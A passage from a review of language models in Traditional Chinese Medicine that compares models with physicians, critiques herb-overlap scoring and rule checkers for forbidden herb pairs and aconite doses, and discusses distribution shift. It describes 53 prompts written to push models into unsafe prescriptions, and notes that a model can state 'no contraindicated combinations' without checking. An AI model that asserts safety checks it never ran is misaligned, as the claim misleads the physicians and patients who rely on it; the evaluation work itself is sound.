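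The researchers also found that the models' advantage was larger on hard cases. Part of this is probably chance, because if the six physicians on a case happen to do badly, the case looks hard and the models look better by comparison, even if the case is no harder than the others.

None of these objections is likely to explain a lead in 55 or more of 60 cases. By senior physicians' standards, the best general models of 2025 wrote better reports on complete case files than a mixed group of TCM physicians. The study did not test whether patients treated on the basis of the models' reports would have done better.

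### Five general models and physicians who used one

Liu and colleagues compared five general models in March 2025, using 160 questions and 30 written cases from the TCM licensing exam. Two senior physicians marked the cases.

| Model | All questions | Hardest questions | Cases (out of 20) | Herbs in the prescription (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 89.2% | 17.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 65.6% | 40.0% | 16.2 | 1.4 |
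| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 37.5% | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| Grok 3 | 50.6% | 22.5% | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 52.5% | 38.3% | 10.0 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 came first here by a wide margin, whereas GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 nearly matched it in the 60-case study half a year later. This is partly because Western models improved, as GPT-5 did far better on LingLan's licensing questions than GPT-4.5 did on this similar set. The marking probably contributed too, because an exam marking scheme, unlike an expert panel, requires a particular formula. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 earned only about 0.4 of the 2 points for naming it.

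Liu and colleagues then gave five published cases to ten TCM physicians, who worked first alone and then with DeepSeek-R1's plan, which they could edit. The physicians scored 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with the model, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 33.8 by itself. Precautions for the patient accounted for about a third of the physicians' gain. Their score for this item rose from 2.39 to 4.00, the same as DeepSeek-R1's. Scores for diagnosing the disease barely changed.

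The physicians modified 62% of DeepSeek-R1's medication recommendations and accepted only 32% unchanged. Their edits did not raise the total score above the model's own, so the changes may have reflected personal habits more than they corrected mistakes. But the evidence is thin, because the model's score rests on five reports and the two experts who marked them co-wrote the study.

Working with DeepSeek-R1 cut physicians' average time per case from 479 to 163 seconds. If the 163 seconds include the 86 that the model took to answer, physicians spent about 77 seconds checking its answer. That may be enough to spot an unsuitable herb, but it leaves little time to reconsider the diagnosis.

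In a similar test in the 60-case study, seven junior physicians wrote reports on the cases before and after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions. The same five experts scored both versions, and the average score rose by 0.836 points (P = 0.016). With seven pairs, the smallest P value possible in this two-sided test is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, so all seven physicians must have improved.

The test had no control group that reviewed the cases a second time without DeepSeek's help, and a second look alone might have raised scores. Copying DeepSeek-R1's answers could also explain most of the gain, since the model scored well above the experienced physicians. Researchers could test whether junior physicians use the suggestions critically by including some wrong ones and counting how many the physicians reject.

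### Acupuncture, stroke and hospital records

Acupuncture provides a check on these results because the treatment is a list of points on the body, which leaves less room for long advice. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Physician-Generated Acupuncture Treatment Protocols*, Liu and Guo (2026) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3, in Chinese and in English, to choose points for 14 cases from the journal *Acupuncture in Medicine*. Ten senior TCM physicians then scored the models' choices and the published ones on seven criteria, without knowing the source of each.

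The physicians' published treatments had the lowest average on five of the seven criteria, but the gaps were small. On choosing points to fit the syndrome, for example, the physicians scored 3.02 out of 5 and the models between 3.22 and 3.44. The groups did not differ significantly on three criteria. Liu and Guo suggest that the criteria favour explicit textbook rules, such as covering the standard points for a disease, over the experience that guides a physician's choice. This is plausible because a model can satisfy more rules by listing more points, and each model listed more than ten on average.

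The models were also inconsistent. When Liu and Guo entered the same cases twice in Chinese, ChatGPT recommended an average of 11.5 acupuncture points the first time and 13.1 the second, with 6.3 in common. Applying the herb F1 formula to these averages gives an overlap of (2 × 6.3)/(11.5 + 13.1), or 0.51. The overlap between ChatGPT's Chinese and English answers was only 0.41, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek. Quite different treatments can therefore receive nearly the same score. The version of ChatGPT is uncertain because Liu and Guo name GPT-5 but date the answers to July 2025, a month before its release.

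Other comparisons mostly favour DeepSeek over OpenAI's models on Chinese material. *Large Language Model Evaluation in Traditional Chinese Medicine for Stroke* found that DeepSeek-R1 scored over 17 points higher than GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, DeepSeek wrote better ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning than ChatGPT or physicians did, though all the patients came from one hospital.

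DeepSeek's advantage is less consistent across medicine as a whole. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* reviewed 283 comparisons with other models, and DeepSeek did better in 44.5%, worse in 25.8% and about the same in the rest. The reviewers rated only 6.8% of the studies as high quality. A hospital therefore has good reason to include DeepSeek in its own tests, but not to assume that it will outperform other models.

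### Why herb overlap favours some specialised models

Newer specialised models do better when scored on matching the herbs a physician prescribed. Lingdan-V2, with 14 billion parameters, matched more of LingLan's reference herbs than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Specialised models did poorly in the 60-case study, but that study tested different models and used different measures.

Suppose a physician prescribed ten herbs for a patient. A general model lists 14 herbs, four of which match, and adds a clear diagnosis and a page of sensible advice. A specialised model lists ten herbs, five of which match, and adds almost nothing. The herb F1 is 8/24, or 0.33, for the general model and 10/20, or 0.50, for the specialised model.

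Suppose a panel scores both reports on the nine dimensions. It gives the specialised model 4 on the three that concern the herbs and 3 on the other six, an average of 3.33. The general model gets 3.5 on the herbs and 4 on the rest, an average of 3.83. The specialised model therefore scores higher on overlap and the general model scores higher with the panel. Both results are valid, because overlap measures how closely a report matches one physician's and the panel gives credit for completeness.

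This cannot be the whole explanation. The leading general models scored at least as well as the physicians on the herbs themselves, and the panel could consult the original prescriptions, so imitation counted to some extent in its ratings too. Training also matters, since Hua and colleagues rewarded Lingdan-V2 directly for overlap. ShizhenGPT-32B, the best of the older specialised models they tested, scored 27.0 on LingLan's prescriptions, below DeepSeek-R1's 32.3.

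ShizhenGPT-32B did much better in the first published tests on TCM-BEST4SDT, by Li and colleagues, outscoring the general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the other specialised models scored below several general ones. Li and colleagues suggest that those models were too small and that their developers had relied too heavily on medical text with too few real clinical cases. ShizhenGPT's results differed so much between the two benchmarks that a hospital has good reason to distrust any single ranking.

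Each of the 60 outpatient cases has the original prescription and six more from other physicians, so researchers could calculate how closely physicians match one another, a human reference that LingLan lacks. They could also run Lingdan-V2 on the same cases and have a panel rate only the herbs and doses, with the advice removed. If Lingdan-V2 still scored below the general models, its higher overlap would seem to reflect little more than the habits of the physicians whose prescriptions it was trained on.

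### What adaptation adds to a strong model

Studies of biomedical models can isolate the effect of adaptation by comparing an adapted model with its original. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical versions did better than their originals on most data sets. Baichuan-M2, for example, had an average win rate of 0.552, against 0.500 for Qwen2.5. This comparison is not quite fair, because Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and the Qwen2.5 version does not.

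Such a gain can disappear when a newer general model comes out. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models improved on their base models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score of all the models tested.

Retrieval can also make the extra training unnecessary. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Google's medical model, MedGemma, did better than the ordinary Gemma when neither was given documents, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers supplied the relevant ones. A hospital whose model lacks a Chinese guideline should therefore try adding the guideline to the prompt before paying for training.

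Training makes more sense for unwritten prescribing habits, and it can also help a small model in a language that its developers neglected. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. This raised the Qwen2.5 models' win rate against a general 24-billion-parameter model to about 3.5 times its previous level. But the adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages, so a similar project in Chinese would need to check for side effects.

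### When a small local model is the better choice

A hospital may prefer a weaker model that it can run on its own computers, mainly for privacy, because patient records then stay in the hospital. Using DeepSeek's online service avoids sending records abroad, but the hospital still has to send them to another company. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so the hospital could run the model itself, but its 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a good desktop computer can provide.

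On a narrow task, a small model may perform almost as well as a larger one. On the private digestive cases of Hua and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Lingdan-V2 had a herb F1 of 52.7, compared with 52.8 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A digestive department could reasonably use the smaller model to draft prescriptions in its own style for a physician to correct. The result gives less support for using it in other departments, because one digestive specialist supplied much of the training data.

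Local models save money less often than one might expect, because a hospital pays for its hardware whether or not anyone uses it, while an online service charges by the amount of text. A village clinic with seven visits a day would probably pay less for an online service, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the cheaper models in the 60-case study. A large hospital with thousands of consultations a day could save money by running its own model. Clinics with unreliable internet may need a local model whatever it costs.

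A local model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it. The provider of an online service can change the model at any time, and the hospital's earlier tests may then no longer apply.

The choice of starting model matters a great deal at this size. Huang and colleagues found that nine of their 29 small models, all of them Qwen models, beat the majority vote of three licensed practitioners, who got 64.9% of the TCM exam questions right. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question, so they might have done better with more time. On 8.4% of the questions, the best model was wrong and the practitioners' majority was right, so a clinic that runs a small model still needs a physician to check its answers.

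## Unsafe herb combinations, doses and drug interactions

A physician checking a model's prescription needs to look first for anything that could injure the patient. Herb overlap scores hardly help, because they give a poisonous herb no more weight than a harmless one. Developers who test safety separately have mostly relied on the traditional incompatibility rules, which list herbs that should not be combined. These rules are easy to program, but they cover only a small part of the possible harms, and the evidence for them is weaker than some papers on language models suggest.

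### How a herbal prescription can harm

Aconite root (*fuzi*) has a narrow margin between a medicinal dose and a poisonous one. Its main poison, aconitine, holds open the sodium channels of heart and nerve cells. The extra sodium makes calcium build up, which can disrupt the heart's rhythm. Tan, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Aconitum carmichaelii*, cite about 5,000 reported poisonings, especially in China and Hong Kong, with symptoms from dizziness and vomiting to shock and coma. *Benefit-risk assessment of the use of toxic botanical drugs in superiority field* reports a similar number of adverse reactions, but in China, Japan and Germany between 2000 and 2010. Neither figure comes with the number of people who took aconite, so the risk per patient is unknown.

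Heat breaks aconitine down into much weaker compounds. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Toxicology and detoxification processing of Fuzi* that the first step of this breakdown reduces toxicity roughly a thousandfold. "Aconite 9 g" can therefore be an ordinary dose or a lethal one, depending on how the supplier prepared the root and how long the patient boils it. A model that gives the right number of grams but leaves out the preparation omits the most important information. *Systematic Evaluation of Toxicity of Aconite Based on Bibliometric Method* counts improper processing (10 cases), build-up in the body (8) and taking aconite with wine or food (6) among the factors contributing to toxicity in the literature.

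Dose errors also matter more for aconite than for most herbs. The models in the 60-case study often differed from physicians by a few grams, which is unimportant for poria. Chen and colleagues count a dose as accurate if it is within 40% of the physician's, so 21 g of aconite would be accurate if the physician prescribed 15 g, the top of the pharmacopoeia's usual range.

Some herbs are dangerous only for certain patients. Safflower and other herbs that stimulate the circulation may cause a miscarriage, and Ming-dynasty books gave the same warning about aconite. Herbs can also interact with Western drugs. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, causes bleeding if its effect is too strong and fails to prevent clots if it is too weak. Physicians have reported excessive effects in patients who added salvia root (*danshen*), while ginseng may weaken the drug. Large amounts of liquorice lower the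 body's potassium, which makes the heart drug digoxin more toxic. This is a concern with language models because liquorice is the herb they added most often compared with physicians.

### The incompatibility rules and their evidence

The Eighteen Incompatibilities form three groups. Aconite must not be combined with fritillaria, trichosanthes, pinellia, ampelopsis or bletilla. Liquorice must not be combined with kansui, Peking euphorbia, genkwa flower (*yuanhua*) or the seaweed *haizao*. Veratrum must not be combined with ginseng, white peony or several other roots. The Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms include cloves with curcuma root, and ginseng with *wulingzhi*, the droppings of flying squirrels.

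*In Vitro Nephrotoxicity Induced by Herb-Herb Interaction* traces the idea behind these rules to China's earliest surviving herbal, and says physicians have mostly avoided the prohibited pairs but have sometimes used them for rare and stubborn diseases. Chen and colleagues call the rules "pharmacological facts" and the prohibitions absolute. They cite *Study on Incompatibility of Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), which concludes only that the rules are "probably scientifically based".

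Long and colleagues first linked drugs that appear in the same formula, using 330 drugs and 362 textbook formulas. They did not test the herbs on people or animals. The prohibited pairs were 2.46 links apart on average, compared with 2.17 for all drugs. But physicians who follow the rules don't use these pairs in the same formula, so the pairs would be further apart even if every combination were harmless.

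The researchers also used a computer to compare the drugs' chemistry, based on 8,514 compounds. The listed pairs were less alike than average in their general chemical properties (a distance of 2.07 compared with 1.64) but more alike in how their compounds fit 15 liver enzymes that break down drugs (2.40 compared with 4.25). The second result suggests a plausible mechanism for harm, because two herbs that compete for the same enzyme could leave more poison in the blood. It is weak evidence of actual harm, though, because the method gives every compound in a herb equal weight, whatever its amount.

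Laboratory studies of single pairs give stronger but mixed evidence. *The toxicology and detoxification of Aconitum* reports that prepared aconite became more toxic to the heart when combined with any of its five forbidden partners. *Studies on the Incompatibility between Bulbus fritillariae and Radix aconiti praeparata* found that boiling fritillaria with aconite did not release more of the toxic alkaloids, but that fritillaria increased the absorption of one of them from the gut. More absorption could strengthen both the intended effect and the poisoning, so the outcome may depend on the proportions and the patient. *Licorice-Yuanhua Herbal Pair Induces Ileum Injuries* found that liquorice combined with genkwa damaged the lining of the small intestine.

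Liquorice combined with kansui had better results in rats with abdominal fluid caused by cancer. *Kansui-liquorice enhances the "water-expelling" effect of Gansui Banxia decoction in rats* concludes that the herbs are "not absolutely incompatible". This result is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban, although a combination that helps rats with cancer may still injure people.

The Chinese pharmacopoeia lists the Eighteen Incompatibilities under "Attention" in its herb entries, usually with a phrase meaning "not advisable". The genkwa study describes this as a prohibition, but also names classical formulas that contain forbidden pairs and are still in clinical use, such as Gansui Banxia decoction.

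A warning is not reliable just because it is old. Zhang and colleagues quote an early text that blames a kind of poisoning on combining aconite with dried ginger. Physicians now often prescribe the two together, and the literature count on aconite lists 11 articles in which ginger made aconite less toxic.

The rules are still a sensible default. Following an unnecessary rule does little harm because a physician can usually find another herb, but ignoring a correct one could kill someone. This justifies caution, but it doesn't prove that every prohibited pair is dangerous. A developer who assumes it does will block some accepted formulas and may overlook larger dangers.

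### One prescription in a rule checker

Chen and colleagues wrote a program that starts each prescription at 1 and subtracts a penalty for each violation:

S = max(0, 1 − sum of penalties)

The penalty is 0.5 for a pair from the Eighteen Incompatibilities, 0.3 for one from the Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms, and 0.1 for a herb classed as highly toxic, such as raw aconite. The program also recognises some alternative herb names.

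Their example prescription for spleen-*qi* deficiency with dampness contains codonopsis 15 g, atractylodes 12 g, poria 15 g, liquorice 6 g, tangerine peel 9 g, pinellia 9 g and amomum 6 g. It has no forbidden pair and scores 1. Suppose the patient also feels cold, and a model changes the prescription in one of the following ways.

| Change | Penalties | S |
|---|---|---|
| Adds prepared aconite 9 g | Aconite with pinellia, 0.5 | 0.5 |
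| Adds raw aconite 9 g | Aconite with pinellia, 0.5; highly toxic herb, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adds prepared aconite 9 g and kansui 1 g | Aconite with pinellia, 0.5; liquorice with kansui, 0.5 | 0 |
| Removes pinellia, adds raw aconite 9 g | Highly toxic herb, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Removes pinellia, adds prepared aconite 90 g | None | 1 |

The last two prescriptions are probably the most dangerous after the one with raw aconite and pinellia, yet they get the best scores. Raw aconite can kill a patient on its own, but its penalty is only 0.1. A dose of 90 g is six times the usual maximum but gets no penalty, because the scoring formula does not include doses. The developers chose the penalties, and nobody has fitted them to records of how often patients were harmed.

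S also makes up only a tenth of Chen and colleagues' main prescription score. The forbidden pair in the first row would lower that score by 0.05, and a model could regain that 0.05 by matching slightly more of the physician's doses.

### Fifty-three prompts designed to cause violations

Every model scored 1.0 for safety on the 871 ordinary test cases at every stage of training, but this does not rule out unsafe prescriptions. About 5% of the model-assisted prescriptions that Chen and colleagues screened for training broke the rules. If the test prescriptions had broken them as often, with a penalty of 0.5 each time, the average score would be about 0.97, which rounds to 1.0. The scoring program also failed to find the herbs in many long answers, so it could not detect violations in them.

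To show differences between the models, the researchers wrote 53 harder prompts. Of these, 24 are direct requests for something that breaks a rule, 17 describe a situation that invites a violation, and 12 test whether the model detects a danger without a hint. The violation rate is the share of answers with S below 1, so an answer with one highly toxic herb counts the same as one with three forbidden pairs.

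The violation rate was 0.285 for GPT-5, 0.263 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.271 for Mistral-7B after all four stages of training. Chen and colleagues count this among the three measures on which their small model beats GPT-5, but the difference of 0.014 amounts to less than one of the 53 prompts (0.014 × 53 = 0.74). With so few prompts, chance alone could move each rate by about 0.12 in either direction, so the test cannot rank these three models.

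Several of the rates, including 0.285 and 0.271, also do not correspond to a whole number of violations in 53 answers. The researchers may have averaged several runs or left out unreadable answers, and either would make a difference of 0.014 even harder to interpret.

BenTsao, a small Chinese medical model from 2023 that did not receive the paper's training, had a violation rate of 0.198, lower than both the tuned Mistral-7B and the larger tuned Mistral model (0.211). This contradicts the paper's claim that its tuned models had fewer violations than all the models it had not trained. However, BenTsao was also poor at writing prescriptions, and a model that names few herbs has few chances to combine the wrong ones. A fair safety test would therefore report how often each model gave a usable prescription, and count violations among those.

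These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since few physicians ask a model for a forbidden pair, but they show that a model may write one when asked. That matters more if patients can use the model directly, because a patient may ask for a combination they read about online without knowing it is forbidden.

### Training a model to avoid forbidden pairs

Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation in the last stage of training to target these violations. They took 37,098 prescriptions that had passed the checker and human review, and paired each with a bad copy with a forbidden herb added, such as kansui in a prescription containing liquorice.

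The violation rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 0.115 to 0.038, or from about six of the 53 prompts to two. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose from 0.132 to 0.189, or from seven prompts to ten. The other nine models tested all improved. The average improvement was about two prompts. Most of the individual changes could be chance, but the overall direction suggests that the training helps a little.

The researchers suspect that the bad copies were too obvious. Each was a sound prescription with one forbidden herb added, so a model could learn to avoid that pattern without learning to resist a prompt that gradually leads up to the forbidden pair. They also had no comparison group given the same amount of further training without the safety examples, so some of the improvement may come from the further training in general.

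An earlier training stage had a larger effect on Gemma-2-9B. It taught the model to write out its reasoning and end with a check for forbidden pairs, and the model's rate fell from 0.340 to 0.094. The same stage slightly raised the rate of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.382 to 0.401. A model can write "no contraindicated combinations" without checking for any, because most of its training examples ended with those words.

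Two TCM practitioners also rated the safety of prescriptions from the larger Mistral model. Their average rating rose from 3.9 out of 5 after plain fine-tuning to 4.8 after the safety training. The model had full marks from the checker on ordinary cases from the start, so the practitioners probably saw problems that the rules do not cover, such as unsuitable doses.

### Checking the prescription afterwards

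Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that checking a model's answers afterward is simpler and more reliable than training for enforcing fixed rules. Their test almost guarantees this conclusion, because an answer counted as a violation only if the checker detected it. Running the same checker before anyone saw the answers would have stopped every violation in the results, including GPT-5's. Even the best of the trained models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, still produced two violations.

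Such a check still depends on recognising the herbs' names. About 4% of the names in Chen and colleagues' hospital records had no standard match. If these were spread evenly, a forbidden pair would have at least one unrecognised name about 8% of the time (1 − 0.96²). The program should therefore stop and flag any unknown name for a person to review, instead of treating the herb as safe.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, describe a system with several such checks in layers. The model proposes a syndrome and a prescription, and ordinary software then applies fixed limits:

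- 14 pairs from the Eighteen Incompatibilities and 8 from the Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms
- maximum doses for 15 toxic herbs, taken from the pharmacopoeia
- a ban on 14 herbs if the patient is pregnant
- human review for children under 14 and adults over 70
- a refusal to prescribe Western drugs or recommend surgery

If a prescription breaks a rule, the system blocks it and the model writes a new one. This is better than deleting the offending herb, which may be the one the formula depends on. The new prescription can also break a rule. If a model broke the rules 28.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would break them three times in a row in 2.3% of cases (0.285³), and real errors tend to repeat. The system therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which a physician takes over.

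The dose limits would stop the prescription with 90 g of aconite that Chen and colleagues' checker passes. The layered system is therefore safer in design, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Liu and colleagues ran 21 software tests, some of them unrelated to prescriptions. The tests included blocking liquorice with kansui, flagging 50 g of ephedra, and blocking safflower for a pregnant patient. The main experiment, on 200 published cases, stopped once the system had identified the syndrome, so the safety checks never ran, and no TCM expert reviewed the outputs. A more useful test would plant known errors in several hundred realistic prescriptions and count the errors the system catches and the good prescriptions it blocks.

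The two systems also encode the same traditional rules differently. Chen and colleagues use 6 core pairs for the Eighteen Incompatibilities, which they expand with related names, and 10 for the Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms. Liu and colleagues use 14 and 8. *Understanding the ancient classic and famous prescriptions* takes 89 forbidden pairs from a reference book. The numbers differ partly because some sources count eighteen herbs and others eighteen pairs, and because one old name, such as fritillaria, can cover several modern drugs.

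Some differences between lists of forbidden herb pairs could change a checker's result. Chen and colleagues name four forbidden partners for aconite but leave out ampelopsis, which other lists include. If their program also leaves it out, it will allow aconite with ampelopsis. Violation rates from two research groups are therefore comparable only if both used the same list, and a hospital buying a checker should ask to see its list.

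### What models know about herb safety

A model may break a safety rule because it never learned the rule or because it fails to apply it when writing a prescription. *MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge directly, with 50 fill-in and 50 multiple-choice questions on the safety of herbs and acupuncture, including toxicity and pregnancy. Another language model marked the fill-in answers.

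| Model | Fill-in questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with worked examples | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Baichuan-M1 (medical) | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical) | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8 | 48.0 |

The best models got about one multiple-choice question in ten wrong. Kong and colleagues report that all the models often missed rare contraindications and patient-specific restrictions, and chose plausible wrong answers instead. Both medically trained models in the table scored below the best general ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice score from 82.0 to 74.5 but raised Claude's from 48.0 to 53.2.

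Some of the results should be treated with caution. DISC-MedLLM, an older medical model, got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to parse its answers. When prompts include no worked examples, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores on all twelve of the benchmark's data sets, which looks like a copying error. With 50 questions, a difference of two or three answers between models means little. Newer models would probably score higher, but a high average is least informative for questions on rare contraindications.

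A high "safety" score on a benchmark may not show that a model handles toxic herbs such as aconite safely. In TCM-BEST4SDT, by Li and colleagues, the content-safety questions test whether a model refuses questions outside medicine. The benchmark covers forbidden herb pairs, pregnancy and toxic herbs in its case questions, where a judge model compares the answer with a reference.

### Dangers that are not on the lists

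In an invented example, a 66-year-old man with poor kidney function takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. He reports chest pain when he climbs stairs. A model diagnoses blood stasis and prescribes salvia root 15 g, chuanxiong 9 g, safflower 9 g and liquorice 6 g.

The prescription scores 1 in Chen and colleagues' checker, and it should also pass every layer of Liu and colleagues' system. It contains no forbidden pair and none of the classic poisons, and the patient is neither pregnant nor over 70. But the salvia could strengthen the warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Liquorice can make the body retain salt and water, which is worse when the kidneys work poorly. Neither system checks the herbs against the patient's other drugs or his kidney tests.

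A hospital could add a list of herb-drug interactions and connect the checker to its pharmacy and laboratory records. This would probably prevent more harm than refining the traditional pairs, since many older patients take several Western drugs. But much of the evidence on these interactions comes from single-patient reports, so a long list would produce many doubtful warnings, and physicians who see too many warnings stop reading them. A patient may also get warfarin from one hospital and herbs from a village clinic without access to the hospital's records, so the model's questions still have to cover what else the patient takes.

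Rules about herbs cannot detect a wrong diagnosis either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checker would accept cooling herbs for a patient with a cold syndrome. Catching this error would require knowing the right syndrome, which physicians often disagree about. A second opinion from a physician is probably the best available check, and Chinese rules already leave the prescription to a physician.

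The man's chest pain may be the most urgent problem. If his coronary arteries are narrowed, he needs a heart examination soon, and even a harmless prescription could hurt him if it led him to delay. Liu and colleagues' system will not recommend surgery, which is a reasonable limit on treatment by a TCM program, but it would be dangerous if it also kept the program from referring a patient to a surgeon. The system must check for danger signs before the model chooses any herbs, and it must be able to end the consultation with a referral and no prescription.

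## Errors when a model is used outside the setting it was tuned for

A model's test score applies to the patients, physicians and questions in that test, which rarely match those in actual use exactly. The model may be moved from gastroenterology to cardiology, from a city hospital to a village clinic, from physicians to the public, from biomedicine to TCM, or from China to another country. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, called distribution shift, among the main problems that keep such models out of routine care. For TCM models, the most useful measurements of its effects come from studies designed for other purposes.

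### The same diagnosis for 42 of 60 patients

In the 60-case comparison *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, BianCang gave 42 patients the TCM diagnosis *feiwei* (lung atrophy), a chronic weakness of the lungs with cough and frothy sputum. Only five of the 60 patients had a respiratory complaint, so at least 37 of the 42 diagnoses were almost certainly wrong. One of the 42 patients had kidney disease, and another had breast cancer that had spread.

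HuatuoGPT-II gave 32 patients the same formula, Tianma Gouteng decoction, which physicians use mainly for headache and dizziness. It also diagnosed acute hepatitis with jaundice in 17 patients, including a woman with late periods and polycystic ovary syndrome, and migraine in 13, including a patient with an inflamed thyroid.

BianCang's exam results did not predict this. Hua and colleagues found that BianCang's 14-billion-parameter version scored 73.5% on LingLan's hard licensing questions, the best of the specialised models. The 7-billion version scored 70.0%, also ahead of Lingdan-V2's 67.0%. The paper on the 60 cases specifies the BianCang version only in its code repository, but the contrast holds for either size.

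The training data helps explain the exam scores. *BianCang* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists 269,359 exam items in the pretraining data and 108,988 in the fine-tuning data. Only about 70,000 of the 720,000 fine-tuning examples came from hospital records, and the team produced these by filling in hand-written question and answer templates. The model then had to write nine-part reports on outpatients, a format it had probably never seen. A small model can easily give a stock answer to an unfamiliar kind of request.

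Other explanations are possible. In their 2025 study of syndrome differentiation, Chen, Wang and colleagues say that BianCang's developers added cardiology data, but too much of it should produce heart diagnoses rather than lung ones. The researchers also gave every model a sample report to show the format, and a weak model may copy from a sample. But BianCang and HuatuoGPT-II received the same sample and repeated different answers, so copying cannot explain both. A software fault that cut off the patient's details would also make a model repeat the same answer.

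BianCang can tell patients apart when it has options to choose from. On LingLan's cases, the 14-billion-parameter version chose from five options and did far better than the 20% expected from guessing. But when it had to write the prescription, Hua and colleagues measured a herb F1 of 8.2, against 29.8 for Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size. BianCang's score rose to 22.4 when near matches between herb names counted. Counting near matches hardly changes other models' scores, so part of BianCang's low score came from how it wrote the names.

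A hospital can detect this kind of failure without an answer key. It can run the model on varied cases, count how often each diagnosis appears, and check whether the most common one is also that common among real patients. Twenty cases would have been enough for BianCang. A model that gives one diagnosis to 70% of patients has a 98% chance of giving it at least ten times in 20 cases. The hospital can also change one decisive fact, such as replacing a cough with blood in the urine, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

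### Another specialty or another physician

Lingdan-V2 has a milder problem in that it works on different kinds of patients, but much better on those that resemble its training cases. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter version's F1 score for herbs by 17.7 points on the developers' private digestive cases, but by only 6.1 points on the public LingLan benchmark. The two smaller versions show the same pattern.

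| Parameters | Private digestive cases | LingLan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 33.7 to 52.7 (+19.0) | 30.1 to 36.2 (+6.1) |
| 8 billion | 34.2 to 50.7 (+16.5) | 29.8 to 34.5 (+4.7) |
| 14 billion | 35.1 to 52.8 (+17.7) | 30.9 to 37.0 (+6.1) |

On the private cases, the largest model's recall doubled from 27.1% to 55.4%, while its precision stayed at about 52%. For a reference prescription of ten herbs, the model went from listing roughly five herbs, of which 2.7 matched, to listing nearly eleven, of which 5.5 matched. It had learned how long these prescriptions usually are. It had also learned which herbs they contain, since adding herbs at random would have lowered the precision.

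The herbs could reflect digestive medicine in general or one physician's habits. One digestive specialist supplied many of the training cases, while LingLan's come from more than 300 physicians in many specialties. Hua and colleagues do not say who wrote the 4,348 private test cases. The test set is almost exactly a tenth the size of the 43,469 digestive prescriptions they set aside for training, so they may have split a single collection, though the ratio could be a coincidence. If the specialist also wrote the test cases, the score of 52.8 mostly measures how well the model imitates a physician whose cases it was trained on.

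Two simple analyses would help settle this. The first is to score LingLan's digestive cases separately. A large gain there would suggest that the model had learned something about digestive complaints, because other physicians wrote most of those prescriptions. The second is to score a fixed prescription of the specialist's ten favourite herbs, which uses no information about the patient. If it scored 45 on the private cases, little of the model's 52.8 would be due to syndrome differentiation.

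Developers build some assistants for one specialty from the start, such as the gastroenterology model that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *GastroTCM*. This is reasonable as long as the software restricts the model to that specialty. A patient who comes to a digestive clinic with nausea may have a heart problem or be pregnant, so being at the clinic does not guarantee that the patient belongs there.

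### Another hospital level or region

Serious diseases are rarer in village clinics than in specialist departments, and this changes what a model's warning means. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a certain stomach disease (its sensitivity, s) and correctly passes 90% of those who do not (its specificity, c). If a share p of patients has the disease, the probability that a flag is right is

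s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist department, 20% have the disease | Village clinic, 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Missed | 20 | 1 |
| Flags that are right | 69% | 8% |

At seven visits a day, a village doctor would get about five false alarms a week and one correct alarm every 16 days. Most doctors would soon ignore the alarms. A second test of the same accuracy, if its errors were independent of the model's, would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 45%. The model may therefore be useful, but only for choosing who gets another test.

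The clinic can detect the change from the share of patients flagged, f, before anyone knows who was ill:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the model flags 10.8% of patients, then p, the share who have the disease, is (0.108 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 1%. This estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in a village clinic as in a large hospital, which is often wrong. Patients in a large hospital tend to have advanced disease with obvious symptoms, while village patients may come in earlier, so the model would probably miss a larger share of them. Finding out how many it misses requires following up patients it did not flag.

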